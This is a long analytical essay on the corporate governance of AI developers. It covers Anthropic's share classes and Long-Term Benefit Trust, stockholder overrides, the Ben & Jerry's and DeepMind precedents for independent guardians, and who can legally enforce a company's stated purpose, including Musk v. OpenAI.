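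Under the 2023 agreements, trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trust before certain major decisions. Advance notice is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's right of approval, but it gives the trustees time to speak to the directors.

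### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. It divides the common stock into five classes, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes each one.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total together | Yes |
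| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares can be confused with OpenAI's, whose holders choose OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's carry almost no votes and usually convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to someone unconnected.

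The founders' Class F share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote on general matters. If Class A holders have *A* votes, the Class F share has *A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004*A*. It would carry about 10.04 billion votes if there were 10 billion Class A votes, and about 11.04 billion if Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares. Founders of other companies gradually lose voting power as they issue new stock to raise money, but Anthropic's founders will not.

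Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Anthropic's five other co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four members can therefore decide most general stockholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone.

If the founders fail to reach a majority, their share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The rule will matter more once one of the seven founders leaves, because six people can tie on a yes-or-no question, while seven can't if they all vote. In a tie, public stockholders would in effect decide the result.

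The founders' Class F share was added late. Anthropic published seven drafts of its registration statement, and *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026), a lawyer's comparison of them, found no Class F share in the first. In that draft, only the trust had special control.

### Who fills the seven seats

News reports describe the trust's power over the board in two ways. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which carries an Associated Press article, gives a more qualified account:

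- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other stockholders elect three, and the founders' 50.1% decides those elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director counts as a Class T director. The trust then has a nominal majority of four seats out of seven, but it can freely fill only three of them.

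Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, and KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice of a fourth director.

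Under the 2023 design, the trust was to elect three of five directors. It now elects three of seven without needing anyone's consent, so its unconditional share of the board has fallen from 60% to about 43%.

### If the trust and the founders disagreed

If Anthropic's managers want to release a model but the trustees believe it needs another six months of testing, the trustees cannot order a delay. They can try to persuade the directors, who have their own legal duty to balance the company's interests and may disagree with the people who appointed them.

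Assume for simplicity that the first six directors side with whoever elected them. The outcome then depends on the seventh.

| Seventh director | Vote on a motion to stop the release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the trust | Passes 4–3 | Delay |
| Supports the founders | Fails 3–4 | Release |
| Abstains, or the seat is empty | Fails 3–3 | Release |

A tie helps the founders because the managers can go ahead unless the board stops them, and under Delaware's default rule a board acts only by a majority of the directors present. If the trust lost the vote, it could replace its three directors with more determined ones, but they would still have only three votes. Replacing the seventh director would require the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors must go to the trouble of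 removing them and may be unable to remove a majority. Anthropic might already have released the model by the time the trustees had removed them.

The founders cannot easily remove an independent-minded seventh director either, because the trust controls the Class T share. If the trust chose well at the start, it could therefore win the vote on whether to delay. This depends largely on whether the nominating committee would accept a candidate willing to vote against the founders.

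If the founders wanted the delay and the trust's directors thought it too cautious, the delay would stand unless four directors overruled the founders, who run the company. The structure works well for careful founders who face impatient investors, but it is less reliable when the founders themselves are in a hurry.

The trust cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or any other employee, the company confirmed in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The board can dismiss him if four directors agree. During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing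 the trust, thought the same thing could happen there.

Hadfield's answer is closer to the legal position. The trust's design does not prevent a majority of directors from dismissing a chief executive, and staff could respond by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. But unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Anthropic's must consider investors' returns and some of them are chosen by stockholders, so a sudden dismissal is less likely.

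### How stockholders can override the trust

The 2023 agreements allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' agreement.

Anthropic called the stockholders' override a "failsafe" and argued that people rarely get a new structure right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders if the trustees act badly. The majority needed for an override was to rise as the trust gained power, since Anthropic would by then have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

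A critic responded in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because an override that needs 95% of the votes is very different from one that needs 60%. In June 2026, a Fortune article on a paper by the governance researchers Fried and Reiter still described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

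The registration statement appears to have kept an override but changed who can use it. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' votes come from the Class E shares, and the number of votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The Class F share's 50.1% applies to general matters, so the founders cannot remove the trust's powers by winning an ordinary stockholder vote.

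This change protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it more exposed to the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. If the founders lost the 4–3 vote on a delay, they could ask employees to help them weaken the trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, but Anthropic's employees would also have votes.

Tying those votes to charity reduces the danger, because employees who have pledged most of their shares gain less personally from risky growth. But they may still want the charity to receive as much as possible, and they may also own shares they have not pledged.

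### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date, but the process of ending it starts if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Five of the seven would usually have to leave for that to happen. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, so the whole process takes about 18 months. Other events, such as the closure of Founder LLC, can also end the founders' special vote. The Class E shares expire at the same time as the Class F share.

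The trust keeps its Class T share when this happens. Class A stockholders gain control of the other elections and of general matters, and the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer with most of the Class A shares could then win the three ordinary seats, but would still lack a majority of the seven directors. Winning all three would take three annual elections if each seat were in a different group.

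Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the share passed to someone not committed to the mission. The remaining safeguard would be little more than the ordinary duties of a PBC's directors. The safeguards are therefore weakest if the founders and the trust have both lost their shares.

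### The argument over the founders' power

Anthropic defends the Class F share by describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. Splitting the vote among seven people also gives each of them less power than a single controlling founder would have.

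While the founders vote together, outside investors cannot assemble the majority needed to drop Anthropic's PBC status. They also cannot sell control to a bidder who plans to neglect the mission, the danger Hart and Zingales saw in public companies. Anthropic told investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that no public company had used one quite like it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

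The founders are the mission's main protection against investors, but they could also decide to weaken the mission, and only the trust and the law protect against that. Unless the charter requires a larger vote, their 50.1% would be enough for stockholder approval, though the board would also have to agree.

The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express lists their holdings at the end of September 2026, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. These amount to roughly 9% of the company and were worth about $141bn at the offering price of $83 a share, or an average of $20bn per founder.

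The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 5%, their holdings would fall by about $7bn. After the donations, about $1.4bn of that loss would be their own, or $200m each. This is a small sum to someone with $4bn left, and the founders may care far more about safety than about money. The trustees would lose nothing, which is a good reason to give them the final say on such a delay, though the present structure does not.

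Outside stockholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they could not change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The Legal 500 considers this a fair bargain, because Anthropic set up the founders' control before it sold any shares to the public, and buyers could allow for it in the price they paid. By contrast, the founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to strengthen their control years after its listing and ended up in court. The wider public, which bears most of the risk from AI, was not a party to Anthropic's bargain with investors and depends on the trustees to represent it.

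### The listing and its pressures

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3bn. The next day the banks that managed the sale bought more shares, bringing the total to $93.5bn, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6bn of this and the founders nearly all the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26bn for Class N shares.

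The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Anthropic's unusual structure clearly did not deter enough investors to leave the offering short of buyers, although Weiss and others have argued that such structures put investors off. The shares might still have fetched more with ordinary voting rights.

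The listing gives outside investors little power inside the company, but their reactions to Anthropic's decisions now show immediately and publicly in its share price. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would erase $15bn of market value within a day. Employees would notice, because many own shares and some could start selling on the first day of trading. Once their restrictions on selling end, staff can sell in an open market, so a crisis is less likely to take away their only chance to sell than it was at OpenAI in 2023. However, they can also see the value of their shares change every day.

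Public scrutiny could also help the trust. Gadinis expects investors to ask more questions now that Anthropic is a public company, and the company to answer them partly because it wants investors' confidence. Its financial reports and disclosures will give trustees and the public information that a private company could withhold. But investors will mostly ask about risks that could hurt the share price.

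Commercial contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic than its stockholders do. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments. The money it received from the public offering and the technology companies brings this to about $249bn, before fees and excluding what it has earned and spent since. thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, more than three times as much. These include $111bn to Google, $110bn to Amazon and $31bn to Microsoft for cloud computing, which Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

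Google and Microsoft cannot vote their Class N shares in ordinary stockholder decisions, so neither can use them to elect a director. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power, which gives them a claim on its future revenue that does not depend on votes. If the trust's directors won a six-month delay, Anthropic would still owe them for the computing power it had ordered.

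## The risks of directors who can override investors

Critics usually predict that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust will do too little, because founders, staff and business partners will press them to put profit first. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree that this could happen but argue that guardians of a company's mission may also do too much. Their main evidence comes from the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's.

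### Why a guardian might do too much

Fried and Reiter think that companies install guardians in the belief that a company should benefit society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to run it that way, and that people who answer only to themselves can.

Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who can override investors can represent society. Investors can judge a chief executive by the company's profits, pay them in shares and replace them if they do badly. Benefit to humanity has no comparable measure, so a company cannot tie these directors' pay to it, and directors who choose their own successors never face a vote. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Such directors may give way to investors, but they may also misjudge the mission or use the company for a personal cause.

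Fried and Reiter warn of "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They accept that an arrangement may be working as intended if its guardians cost investors money but advance the mission.

How far guardians can go depends on whether investors can remove them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them, and "partly insulated" if a large enough majority of investors can. They class the guardians of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as fully insulated and Anthropic's as partly insulated. They know of no other company that has combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' returns.

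### The board Unilever accepted

By 1999 the shares of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, had lost nearly half their peak value. The multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000 and, to secure the deal, accepted a board it could not control. Nine of the 11 seats were for independent directors, who elected one another and the chair. Unilever filled the other two. A court filing, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), quotes a clause of the merger agreement that barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

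Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. This division was open to dispute, because a decision about where to sell ice cream can be both operational and political.

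For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected because the closure would have devastated the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, under a licence that also covered territories Israel had occupied in 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling in the settlements, and Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

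The board and Unilever disagreed even about the announcement. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC that this was not its position. US senators criticised the decision, at least half a dozen states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board had tried to let his licence expire, but he ended up owning the business. Fried and Reiter's charge of "double trouble" depends on this reversal.

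The board did win some concessions. It sued Unilever the following month, and they settled in December. Unilever promised $5m for human rights groups and later agreed to spend $2m a year for at least ten years on buying Palestinian almonds or supporting the farmers who grow them. But the settlement led to more disputes. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund two groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking its promises and censoring statements about Israel.

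Fried and Reiter argue that the board had strayed from its mission, which the company's articles call "nonpartisan" and which had previously concerned matters such as sustainability and hormones given to dairy cows. But the same passage of the articles commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which directors could sincerely read as covering the occupied territories. OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity" is at least as open to interpretation.

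### How the owner regained control

Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever made the move partly to be rid of Ben & Jerry's board.

Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) counts six departures from a board of eight, which left two directors linked to the owners. The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful use of the governance rules, according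 to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the claims against Unilever and part of an eighth, while some claims about corporate control continue. Within days Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the appointments were improper, but the company maintained that they followed the merger agreement. In October Cohen and fellow founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate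 ice cream brand from Magnum*.

The company told Food Processing that it had recently campaigned on voting rights and support for refugees (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). Cohen complains that it avoids criticising the Trump administration, although the company's spokesperson pointed to a post that criticised it. The social mission has therefore continued under the new directors, but the owner now has much more influence over who interprets it.

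These events weaken the more favourable assessment in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), which found in spring 2025 that the independent directors' majority had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. Within a year Magnum had emptied their seats without formally dismissing anyone. A ban on removing independent directors is of little use if the owner can rewrite the eligibility rules, unless a court decides that the new term limit was unlawful.

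They also cast doubt on whether the Ben & Jerry's board was "fully insulated". Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the change was disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as if the directors were unaccountable.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought similar protection. Before the sale, the two companies reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, reports that the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create. The membership was secret, though the board was rumoured to include DeepMind's three founders.

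The founders later asked for more, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google rejected the request in April 2021 after years of negotiation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Verge Today. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI team, Google Brain.

Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference between DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's. Unilever accepted an independent board as a condition of buying Ben & Jerry's. DeepMind asked for a new legal status when Google already owned it and was paying for its large losses. The earlier agreement was no substitute, because it applied only to AGI and gave the ethics board no power over less capable systems.

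If 9to5Google's account is right, DeepMind's ethics board could also, on paper, have overridden the company's owner. Fried and Reiter do not include DeepMind among their three companies, and it provides little evidence for or against their argument because the board's main power depended on a technology that DeepMind had not yet built.

DeepMind's experience also shows how hard it is to find suitable outsiders, since people who understand AI well enough to oversee a developer may also want to compete with it. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, and both then helped to start OpenAI, a direct competitor. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt double-crossed. The account may be one-sided, since Mallaby's book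 draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Some successful companies have outside investors but have long been controlled by a trust or foundation that those investors do not choose. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey and can elect every director. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of Novo Nordisk's directors.

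Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controllers need the companies to make money. Hershey's trustees must support a school with income from the company. The Danish foundation that controls Novo Nordisk pays for medical research and humanitarian work, and its other purpose, giving the company a stable base, requires little more than keeping control. Directors may still favour the trustees' preferences over those of other investors, but neither mission requires the company to give up profitable products, as OpenAI's mission might.

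The distinction is sound, but OpenAI falls partly on both sides of it. Its foundation funds charitable work from its stake in the business, much as the Hershey trust does. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this may make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

### What a kill switch changes

Fried and Reiter recommend that companies with guardians copy what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", the stockholders' override in its 2023 agreements. They expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians will avoid provoking investors who can remove them. They acknowledge that the override also makes guardians less able to protect the public.

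This cost can be large, as the table shows for three cases with a hypothetical kill switch. The last case is the $1bn delay from the earlier example.

| Guardians' decision | Result without a kill switch | What investors could do with one |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose closing the Waterbury factory, 2008 | Factory stays open, by the board's account | Unilever removes the board and closes it |
| End the Israeli licence, 2021 | Public dispute and lawsuits | Unilever removes the board before the announcement |
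| Delay an AI model (invented figures) | Investors lose $950m; others gain $2.45bn | Investors remove the guardians and release the model |

Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so a kill switch would have let it dismiss the board at any time. Using it could have prevented the 2021 dispute, but also the board's apparent success in 2008. At a company with many shareholders, those who care about the mission can more easily stop the kill switch from being used if it requires a larger majority.

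Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would remove guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger. Investors might want to avoid the danger themselves, or fear public criticism and government intervention. Their view is plausible if the danger is obvious and would affect everyone, but less so in the example, where a delay only lowers an already small chance of disaster. Investors who doubted the estimate could sincerely call the guardians unreasonable.

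Their account also predates Anthropic's listing, and outside investors may no longer control its switch.

### How much three companies can show

Two of Fried and Reiter's three companies had a public crisis, and the exception, Anthropic, was the only one with a kill switch. But if exactly two of the three had been certain to have a crisis for reasons unrelated to the kill switch, Anthropic would still have had a one-in-three chance of being the exception. Its trust was also less than three years old when their paper appeared, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board had operated for about 21 years before its dispute became public. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but they are confident that the kill switch makes one less likely.

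The financial damage from the Ben & Jerry's dispute is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10bn in Unilever's market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, and to the later departure of its chief executive. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and according to the headline of the article they cite, rising commodity prices caused the fall. Another headline they cite links the chief executive's departure to a failed deal involving the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. New York's pension fund, one of those that sold, held $111m of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of the company. The dispute certainly used up some of Unilever's money and management time, but nobody has shown that it cost the company billions. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes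 in the paper.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits the theory less well. Fried and Reiter argue that by dismissing Sam Altman the directors nearly wiped out investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, since he returned and some safety-minded researchers later left. But the directors lost because staff could move to Microsoft, which suggests that the directors had too little practical power. Investors were in danger for a few days, but OpenAI's valuation rose more than sixfold within two years. Fried and Reiter also accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety. If so, Altman's return did not necessarily reverse their mission.

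Both boards had enough power to start a fight but not to win it, because Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and OpenAI's staff had the knowledge that made the company valuable. A kill switch would make guardians less likely to start such fights. Another option is to give guardians complete control over a narrower question, as OpenAI's safety committee now has over the release of a model. They would then have less room to pursue personal causes, and investors could not overrule a safety decision.

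Harm to investors may also be an accepted consequence of the design. OpenAI warned its early investors that its mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation". During the crisis, one director said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. An investor who invested on those terms can complain that the directors misjudged the danger, but not that they were willing to lose investors' money.

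Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are socially desirable. They aim to point out a drawback that they think few people have recognised. They also doubt that guardians at one or two developers would do the public much good, since rivals without guardians would take up any profitable work that was stopped.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to repeat the events of 2023 soon, because the directors are different, competitors have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. In the short run, they think the guardians may well be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission. They expect the risk that guardians will intervene too much to grow over the decades, as directors nobody can yet name take over, just as nobody in 2000 could have predicted who would lead the Ben & Jerry's board in 2021.

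## Who can enforce a company's stated purpose

When directors neglect a company's mission and its guardians do nothing, others can enforce it in court only if they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Investors, members and public officials may have standing to enforce an AI developer's purpose, but people whom its systems harm or endanger usually do not, whatever the developer's legal form.

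Injured people can still seek compensation. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. The families could have brought the same claims against a conventional company. Someone who only fears that the next model will be dangerous has suffered no injury and generally cannot sue.

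| Arrangement | Who can act | Evidence they can get | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2m of stock if the company is listed | Board records, on request | A court order; damages are unlikely |
| Charity that controls a company | A state attorney general; occasionally a donor | Documents the attorney general demands | Court orders, recovered assets or negotiated terms |
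| CIC | The CIC Regulator, to whom outsiders can complain | Annual reports and the results of an investigation | New directors, a manager or protection of assets |
| Cooperative | Members | Accounts and answers at meetings | A new board or a change of policy |
| B Corp | B Lab, to which outsiders can complain | The company's own evidence and an audit | Loss of the certificate |

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

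Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows shareholders to sue over the duty to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of those affected only if they own, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less.

Delaware makes it harder to sue over a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) balancing duty than over an ordinary duty. As Open Casebook points out, stockholders of a conventional company need no minimum shareholding to bring a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) set a minimum for PBC stockholders only in derivative suits, but the current version applies it to every type of action to enforce the balancing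 duty.

Anthropic's listing shows how much difference the $2m alternative makes. The company had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), and the first-day figures in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) imply a similar number. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $1.1tn. The more familiar valuation of $1.5tn includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, but section 367 counts only outstanding shares.

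Two per cent of Anthropic would be 264 million shares, worth about $22bn. The alternative is $2m of shares, or about 24,100 at $83 each, which 241 people with 100 shares each could supply. The number falls as the price rises, so at the first day's closing price of $97.17, about 20,600 shares were enough.

OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue, a stake that would be worth $25bn at the $1.25tn valuation it has been seeking. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more than 2% and could sue the PBC's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be defendants. Anthropic's trust owns a single share with no financial rights, which would not meet either minimum, so the trust would have to rely on its power over directors.

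A campaign group could afford to become a plaintiff against Anthropic. If it bought the minimum holding and won a court order for a delay that cost stockholders $950m, as in the earlier example, its own share of the loss would be about $1,700, far less than its legal fees. But Delaware's ordinary rules for derivative suits still require a plaintiff to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so the group could not buy shares after a dangerous release and then bring a derivative suit over it.

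### Why a stockholder's claim may still fail

The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* held nearly 30% of MPower's common stock, well above the minimum, but lost because the safe harbour protected the directors' decision. The last condition of the safe harbour excludes decisions that no sensible person would approve. Simmerman and colleagues explain that the court equated such decisions with corporate waste, which means giving up a company's assets for so little that no reasonable businessperson would think the exchange fair. Releasing a profitable AI model would almost never count as waste, however dangerous the model was to other people.

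That leaves a plaintiff to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or did not inform themselves, and both require evidence from inside the company. The court repeatedly stressed that MPower's stockholders had not obtained its books and records, according to the law firm Akerman. Any stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records, but since 2025 this has ordinarily meant formal documents, such as minutes and papers given to the board. A stockholder might therefore not find a worrying test result that managers never showed the board.

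Winning a lawsuit to enforce a company's purpose might not change much. Directors' legal protections make damages unlikely, so the most useful remedy would be an order to stop or reconsider a release. A board that reconsidered with better information could still lawfully make the same choice.

Only investors have the right to sue, and most of them buy shares to make money. An investor might sue for the public's sake, particularly a foundation or a pension fund whose members care about AI safety, but the law doesn't give anyone the job of doing so.

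Once a company lists its shares, US securities law also lets people who bought them sue over materially false statements in its registration statement, even if they hold less than $2m of shares. Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count, so investors have plenty of text to compare with its conduct. But Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its efforts to reduce them may fail. An investor would therefore struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger, and any compensation would go to investors.

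### *Musk v. OpenAI*

A charity has no stockholders, so it can be unclear who may enforce its purpose. Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose as a donor. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, contributed $38m through an intermediary and left its board in 2018. By the time he sued in 2024, he also owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk's standing to challenge OpenAI's plan to remove its business from the nonprofit's control depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block the plan if they had. If they had not, Musk would have no standing, according to Fortune (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company.

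Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue as a relator, a private person who brings a case in the state's name. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his own connection to the charity.

OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial. In a January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, the judge refused on all four claims OpenAI had challenged: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud. Musk argued that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found the evidence unclear but enough for a trial, and ruled that Musk did not lose standing to sue by giving through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

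The jury considered claims that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so the final decision was the judge's. She agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely.

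Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, and November 2021 for the third count. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should have counted against him.

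Musk announced that he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might find it hard to win.

The outcome shows why it can be difficult for donors to hold a charity to its purpose. OpenAI changed in stages over ten years. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little evidence of harm, but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting for more. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI also made it easy for the company to portray his lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor, though few donors without a commercial motive could have afforded the case.

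### What attorneys general can do that Musk could not

State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public, because a charity has no owners to do so and may have billions of beneficiaries. An attorney general doesn't have to show that a particular gift created a trust, or that anyone broke a promise to a donor. California's attorney general has ten years to bring most cases over the misuse of charitable assets, whereas Musk lost because he missed a three-year limit.

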